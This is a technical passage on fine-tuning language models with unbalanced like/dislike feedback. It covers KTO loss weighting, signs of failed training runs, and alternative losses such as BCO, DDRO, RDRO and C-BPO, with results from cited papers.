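Cheng's philosophical argument also has a gap. It draws on Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. But a KTO label concerns a single response, and calling that response bad is no more conclusive than calling it good. In the loss, an undesirable label lowers the probability of one response, just as a desirable label raises it, rather than excluding a whole region of responses as Cheng claims. How much either label affects other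 responses depends on the model. If anything, the rarer label is more informative in Shannon's sense, which measures surprise. At a 1:10 ratio of desirable to undesirable examples, a desirable label carries about 3.5 bits and an undesirable one 0.14, although surprise is only a loose guide to what a model can learn.

The narrowing argument holds for a filter that blocks forbidden responses, but not for training, because each update changes parameters that all responses share. Suppressing one error can therefore bring back another or create a new one. The repeated tokens at 1:100 were probably not among the errors that the undesirable examples illustrated. Even a perfect filter would let through a polite refusal to every question, since a ban on errors does not forbid refusing.

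Cheng claims the advantage for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, but concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid. Even in those first three areas, the evidence is mixed. *MR-Align* (2025) uses a KTO-style loss to make reasoning models more factual, with λ_D fixed at 1. Raising λ_U from 1 to 1.5 increased accuracy on one question-answering test from 36.26% to 37.34%, but at 2.0 accuracy fell to 31.69% on that test and also fell on the two others. If the data had about 2.25 desirable examples for each undesirable one, as the paper's search range implies, the desirable class still had the larger total weight when accuracy dropped. *MR-Align* notes that ordinary KTO typically shows a milder trend.

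Jindal and colleagues also found that, at moderate ratios, losing desirable examples hurt much more than losing undesirable ones. Cheng's argument is a good reason to collect negative labels, since people can often agree more easily on errors than on quality. But it is not evidence that a model learns more from negative labels, and the KTO experiments so far suggest the opposite.

### Signs of failure

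The overall loss can look normal while a run on very unequal data goes wrong. Often the first warning is that the implied rewards of both classes fall together, which Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute to a learning rate that is too high. Ideally only the undesirable rewards fall, while the desirable ones rise or, if the model has already been fine-tuned, stay flat. When undesirable examples dominate, wording that both classes share could produce the same pattern at a normal learning rate. The reward margin can grow even when both rewards fall, for example when desirable rewards fall from 0 to −2 and undesirable ones from 0 to −5. Hugging Face treats a growing margin as a sign of improvement, but developers should also read `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` separately. A run with only undesirable examples has no desirable reward to watch, so a developer should track the log-probability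 of a held-out set of good responses.

When a model memorises its rare examples, its rewards rise on those examples but stay flat on others of the same class. Large weights, many repetitions and many epochs all make this more likely. Detecting it requires holding some rare examples out of training. A developer with 1,700 can do this, though it leaves noticeably fewer to train on. With only 17, it is better to check the model's output for phrases copied from the training set.

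Response length can change sharply even with balanced classes. When Guo and colleagues ran KTO on the full HH data at β = 0.1, the average length rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and the win rate dropped by 6.64%. They suspect saturation. Late in the epoch, the model may have partly forgotten desirable responses it had not yet trained on, and their gradients were then too small to recover them. Two findings by Ethayarajh and colleagues are evidence against a simple version of this hypothesis. KTO without prior fine-tuning kept response lengths roughly stable in their tests, and a value function that saturates on only one side lowered the BBH score by 9.4 points. A more mundane cause is a difference in length between the classes. If most undesirable responses are short, for example, the model may learn to write long ones. Comparing the classes' average lengths before training is a quick way to check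 for this difference.

Incoherent output, such as repeated phrases or meaningless tokens, suggests that training has moved probability from undesirable responses to text that no label covers. The loss does not measure this because it includes only responses in the dataset. Hugging Face's trainer logs `entropy`, which measures how spread out the model's next-token predictions are, and a sudden change may give some warning. The most reliable check is to generate answers to the same few dozen prompts at regular intervals and read them. If the answers start to degrade, an earlier checkpoint is usually a better starting point than the damaged model.

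Finally, the loss may improve only in the common class. Suppose the ratio is 1:100, the weights are equal, and every example starts with a loss of 0.5. If the model learns to avoid all the undesirable responses but learns nothing about the desirable ones, the average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.005, which looks like near-perfect training. The likely cause is an uncorrected class ratio. With λ_D = 100, the same failure would be easier to spot, because the average loss would fall from 0.99 to 0.50 and stay there. Hugging Face's documentation lists only one combined loss among its logged metrics, but a developer can estimate the unweighted desirable loss as 1 − σ(`rewards/chosen` − β × `kl`) and the undesirable loss as σ(`rewards/rejected` − β × `kl`). These estimates are approximate because the logged metrics are averages and σ is nonlinear.

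## Other losses for unbalanced binary feedback

Loss weights can give the desirable and undesirable classes equal influence, but they cannot correct for likes and dislikes that come from different topics, or for examples labeled "undesirable" that nobody actually disliked. Several newer losses for binary feedback address these problems. Unequal counts also affect these losses differently from KTO, although researchers have tested them almost entirely at mild ratios.

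### Binary Classifier Optimization

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) turns the language model into a classifier that separates liked responses from disliked ones. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the implied reward as the classifier's score, s = βr − δ, where δ is a shift common to all responses. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is a liked one is σ(s), and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

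−log σ(s) for a desirable response

−w(x) · log(1 − σ(s)) for an undesirable response

Here w(x) is a weight that depends on the prompt x. The formula averages each class separately and adds the two averages, so the class counts don't affect the balance. If code instead averages over all the examples in a mixed batch, the counts do affect the balance, and the code needs loss weights as KTO does.

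Jung and colleagues justify this loss by its relation to DPO. For one liked and one disliked response to the same prompt, with w(x) = 1, the two cross-entropy terms always add up to more than the DPO loss, so reducing them also lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. The gap is smallest when δ lies halfway between the two scaled rewards. Unpaired data has no such pairs, so Jung and colleagues use the midpoint of the class averages:

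δ = ½ × (average βr of desirable responses + average βr of undesirable responses)

In practice, a moving average keeps δ stable. Each class contributes one average to δ, whatever the size of the class, so δ doesn't move towards the larger class the way KTO's z0 can.

BCO also weights badly ranked examples differently from KTO. At s = −5, a desirable response keeps 99% of its maximum gradient weight under BCO's cross-entropy loss and about 3% under KTO. With BCO, a rare good response that the model rates far too low therefore continues to influence training, but so does a bad response that someone liked by mistake.

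### How unequal counts shift the score

Suppose that a certain kind of response makes up a share p⁺ of the desirable examples and p⁻ of the undesirable ones, and that the code averages over all examples with equal weights. Cross-entropy is lowest when σ(s) equals the fraction of these responses that people labelled desirable. The best score is therefore

s = log(p⁺ / p⁻) + log(n_D / n_U)

The second term is the effect of the class ratio. It is −2.3 when the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples is 1:10 and +2.3 when the ratio is 10:1. Loss weights add log(λ_D / λ_U), so λ_D = 10 with λ_U = 1 cancels the shift at 1:10.

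KTO has no such target score, only an approval threshold that determines whether a response goes up or down. Cross-entropy stops at a score that reflects the odds, and it automatically offsets the unequal counts as it approaches that score. At s = −2.3, the gradient factor is 10/11 for a desirable example and 1/11 for an undesirable one, so one desirable example balances ten undesirable ones. At the same distance from its reference point, KTO gives both classes a factor of 0.083, a third of the maximum, so updates for both classes shrink equally and the imbalance remains.

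A constant shift is harmless if it only changes the level of the scores. When the scores of two responses to one prompt both change by −2.3, the difference between them stays the same, and so do the responses' relative probabilities. An ordinary classifier absorbs the shift in its intercept, a constant it fits along with its other parameters.

A language model has no free intercept. With δ fixed at zero and β = 0.1, a score of −2.3 requires an implied reward of −23 nats, which makes a response ten billion times less likely than under the reference model. Over 200 tokens, that is about 11% less likely per token. The model can't make every possible response this much less likely, because its probabilities must sum to 1, but it can do so for the responses in the training data and move the probability to unlabelled text.

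BCO's midpoint doesn't offset the shift either. By construction, the average scores of the two classes always have a midpoint of zero, while the unweighted loss at 1:10 favours a midpoint of about −2.3 (if the classes overlap symmetrically). Training lowers the rewards, but δ falls with them, so the discrepancy remains and both classes' rewards should drift downwards for as long as training continues. No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction, which comes from the formulas. Setting λ_D = 10 would prevent the drift, as would adding 2.3 to δ, which gives the two classes equal influence from the first step.

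### Likes and dislikes from different prompts

If a model writes well but codes badly, most likes will come from writing prompts and most dislikes from coding prompts. Suppose 1,000 likes and 10,000 dislikes divide as follows, with λ_D = 10 to offset the counts:

| Topic | Likes | Dislikes | Upward and downward weight, λ_D = 10 | w(x) | Upward and downward weight with w(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
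| Writing | 900 | 1,000 | 9,000 and 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 and 9,000 |
| Coding | 100 | 9,000 | 1,000 and 9,000 | 1/9 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

Weighting by count balances the desirable and undesirable totals, but within each topic one label still outweighs the other nine to one. Training therefore raises the probability of typical writing answers and lowers that of typical coding answers, so the model learns to distinguish the topics but learns little about what makes a coding answer good.

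BCO corrects this by multiplying the loss of each dislike by w(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x), the prompt's frequency among likes divided by its frequency among dislikes. To estimate this ratio, Jung and colleagues train a small classifier on embeddings (numerical summaries) of the prompts to predict whether a prompt comes from the liked or the disliked set. They use the predicted odds as w(x).

These odds equal the required ratio only if the two sets are the same size, as the derivation assumes. At 1:10, they are ten times too small. If the code averages each class separately, as BCO's formula does, dislikes then get a tenth of their intended weight. If the code averages over all examples together, the error exactly offsets the unequal counts, and adding λ_D = 10 would correct for them twice. A developer needs to know which average her code uses before she sets the weights.

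The correction also leaves coding with only 10% of the total weight, although coding is where the model most needs to improve. The effective sample size of the 10,000 dislikes falls to about 1,200, because 1,000 of them, the writing dislikes, carry most of the weight. If coding prompts received no likes at all, an accurate w(x) would be zero for those prompts, so training would ignore every coding dislike.

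Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse correction, which puts the inverse ratio on the likes. In the example above, this would give coding 90% of the weight but make the result depend on 100 coding likes. The reverse correction produced the best result on answers from Llama-2-7b-chat but did worse than no prompt correction on answers from gpt-3.5-turbo.

Prompt correction helped in their tests. In one experiment, liked responses came mainly from one group of prompts and disliked responses from another, and the researchers varied how many prompts had both. When only a quarter of the data came from shared prompts, KTO and uncorrected BCO scored below the starting model on the group that supplied the dislikes, while BCO with the correction stayed above it. In another, they labelled gpt-3.5-turbo's answers as liked only if they had the top helpfulness score. A 1.6-billion-parameter model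 then achieved these win rates against gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With prompt correction | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

Neither experiment varied the class ratio. The first used classes of equal size, and the second used whatever ratio the scores produced. BCO's robustness at 1:10 is therefore a prediction that these experiments did not test.

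### Density-ratio methods

Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) aims to make the model reproduce the distribution of desirable responses, without assuming a theory of how people form preferences. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, estimate g = p⁻ / p⁺, which measures how common a response is among undesirable examples relative to desirable ones. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses and that people label a fixed share t of them desirable, whatever the prompt. Substituting the trained model for p⁺ then gives

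g = (e^(−r) − t) / (1 − t)

The loss averages log(1 + g) over the desirable examples and log(1 + 1/g) over the undesirable ones. Because it averages the two groups separately, as BCO's formula does, the number of examples in each group does not determine that group's weight in the loss.

DDRO needs the share t, and the counts provide it only when the data is a fair sample of labelled output. If a researcher discards 90% of the desirable examples from a balanced dataset, the remaining data is 9% desirable, but t is still 0.5. A single t also fits the writing and coding example poorly, because people liked 47% of the rated writing answers and 1% of the coding answers.

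Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden gradient spikes in early runs. One possible cause, based on the formula, is that an undesirable response becomes almost 1/t times as likely as under the reference model, so g approaches zero and the gradient of log(1 + 1/g) grows without limit. At t = 0.5, the response's probability only has to double, an increase of 0.69 nats over the whole response. Higuchi and Suzuki suppressed the spikes by applying log σ to each loss term.

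That repair has a price, as Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out. DDRO's main theoretical attraction is a guarantee that the model converges to the true distribution of desirable responses as the data grows, and the guarantee doesn't cover the modified loss. They trace the instability to the ratio itself, which has no upper limit when some responses occur only among the undesirable examples. Their alternative, RDRO, compares desirable responses with the whole mixture:

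p⁺ / (α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻)

This ratio can never exceed 1/α, where α is the same share as DDRO's t. The loss is

(1 + α) · log(1 + e^r) − r for a desirable response

(1 − α) · log(1 + e^r) for an undesirable response

again with a separate average for each class. At the first step, both classes have equal pull for any α and any class ratio. Training raises a desirable response until it is 1/α times as likely as under the reference model and no further. That limit is 2.4 nats at α = 1/11, so a smaller α lets the model move further. The push on an undesirable response falls to about 1% of its initial strength after 5 nats, compared with more than 50 for KTO at β = 0.1. This might prevent the kind of collapse that KTO suffered at 1:100, but nobody appears to have tested it there.

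Takahashi and colleagues compared the methods on UF-G, with 6,088 desirable and 9,644 undesirable examples (about 1:1.6), and on MIX-14K, with 6,750 of each. They set α to the desirable share of each dataset. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent:

| Model | KTO, 1:1.6 | DDRO, 1:1.6 | RDRO, 1:1.6 | KTO, 1:1 | DDRO, 1:1 | RDRO, 1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
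| Qwen 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

KTO falls furthest behind on the unbalanced data, UF-G, but the ratio may not be the reason. Takahashi and colleagues think the likely reason is that UF-G has only a good or a bad response for each prompt, while MIX-14K has both. They list no loss weights for KTO. With the default weights, its effective ratio on UF-G would have been 0.63, well below the recommended minimum of 1. KTO left Llama 8B with a BBH score of 19% on UF-G, compared with 70% for RDRO. Part of that gap may come from the loss weights, which can be corrected in one line of configuration.

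In an earlier comparison on UF-G, Higuchi and Suzuki got the opposite result on conversation. They trained four older models, and KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval by 14 to 15 points with every one. DDRO beat KTO on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, with all four. Their learning rate for KTO was ten times the one in the later paper, and they used a different judge.

RDRO seems to tolerate a wrong α, because it outperformed DDRO on UF-G at every value Takahashi and colleagues tried. But changing α while the data stays the same doesn't test a different class ratio. Neither paper varied the ratio in a controlled way, so good performance at 1:10 is a prediction for both methods. Higuchi and Suzuki's error bound gives some reason for caution, since the smaller class limits how fast the error shrinks.

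### Negatives that may not be dislikes

Some datasets have no real dislikes, only responses that nobody marked as good. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, for example, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt a model to one user's writing by treating the user's own texts as desirable and other people's texts as undesirable. Many of the other people's texts are good, though, and have features the user would want, such as a sensible headline format. Penalising all of them teaches the model to avoid those features along with other people's style.

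Their method, C-BPO, treats other people's texts as unlabelled, a mixture of suitable and unsuitable examples. If a share α is suitable, the average penalty on the mixture includes α times the penalty that suitable texts would receive. C-BPO estimates that part from the user's own texts and subtracts it. With L⁺ for the cross-entropy loss of calling a text desirable and L⁻ for that of calling it undesirable, the total is

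average L⁺ (own) + max(0, average L⁻ (others) − α · average L⁻ (own)) / (1 − α)

The maximum stops the corrected penalty from becoming negative, which a flexible model could otherwise exploit.

If a phrase is twice as common in the user's texts as in other people's, its best score without the correction is log 2, or 0.69. With α = 0.4, the score rises to log 6, or 1.79, because most of the phrase's appearances in other people's texts now count as suitable. To estimate α, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to recognise the user's texts, then divide its average output on other people's texts by its average output on held-out texts by the user. Averages of 0.2 and 0.8 would give α = 0.25.

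The same idea could help a developer who counts every response without a thumbs-up as undesirable. But it assumes that the desirable examples are typical of the suitable responses that got no thumbs-up, which is doubtful if users only praise exceptional answers.

With equal numbers of the user's own texts and other texts, KTO and BCO both had lower ROUGE-1 scores than plain fine-tuning on the user's texts in all five writing tasks. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with what the user wrote. The averages were 0.324 for KTO, 0.333 for BCO, 0.338 for fine-tuning and 0.359 for C-BPO. On ROUGE-L, which also accounts for word order, KTO and BCO both beat fine-tuning at writing abstracts.

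Ma and colleagues varied the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples, though only from 2:1 to 1:1.5 and only for the 40 users with the most data. They plot the results but don't give exact numbers. A ratio of 1:1.5 did worse than 1:1 when they used less than half of each user's history, and did better only when they used more of the user's own texts. More undesirable examples therefore helped only when there were enough desirable ones.

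Ma and colleagues say that BCO's shift drifts towards the larger class because it averages the whole batch together, so they keep a separate moving average for each class and use the midpoint as the reference point. BCO's published formula already gives the two class averages equal weight, so the criticism applies to code that pools the examples. At a class ratio of 1:1.5 with little user history, C-BPO without separate averages performed worse than plain fine-tuning, so even a mild imbalance can hurt performance when the reference point depends on the class mix.
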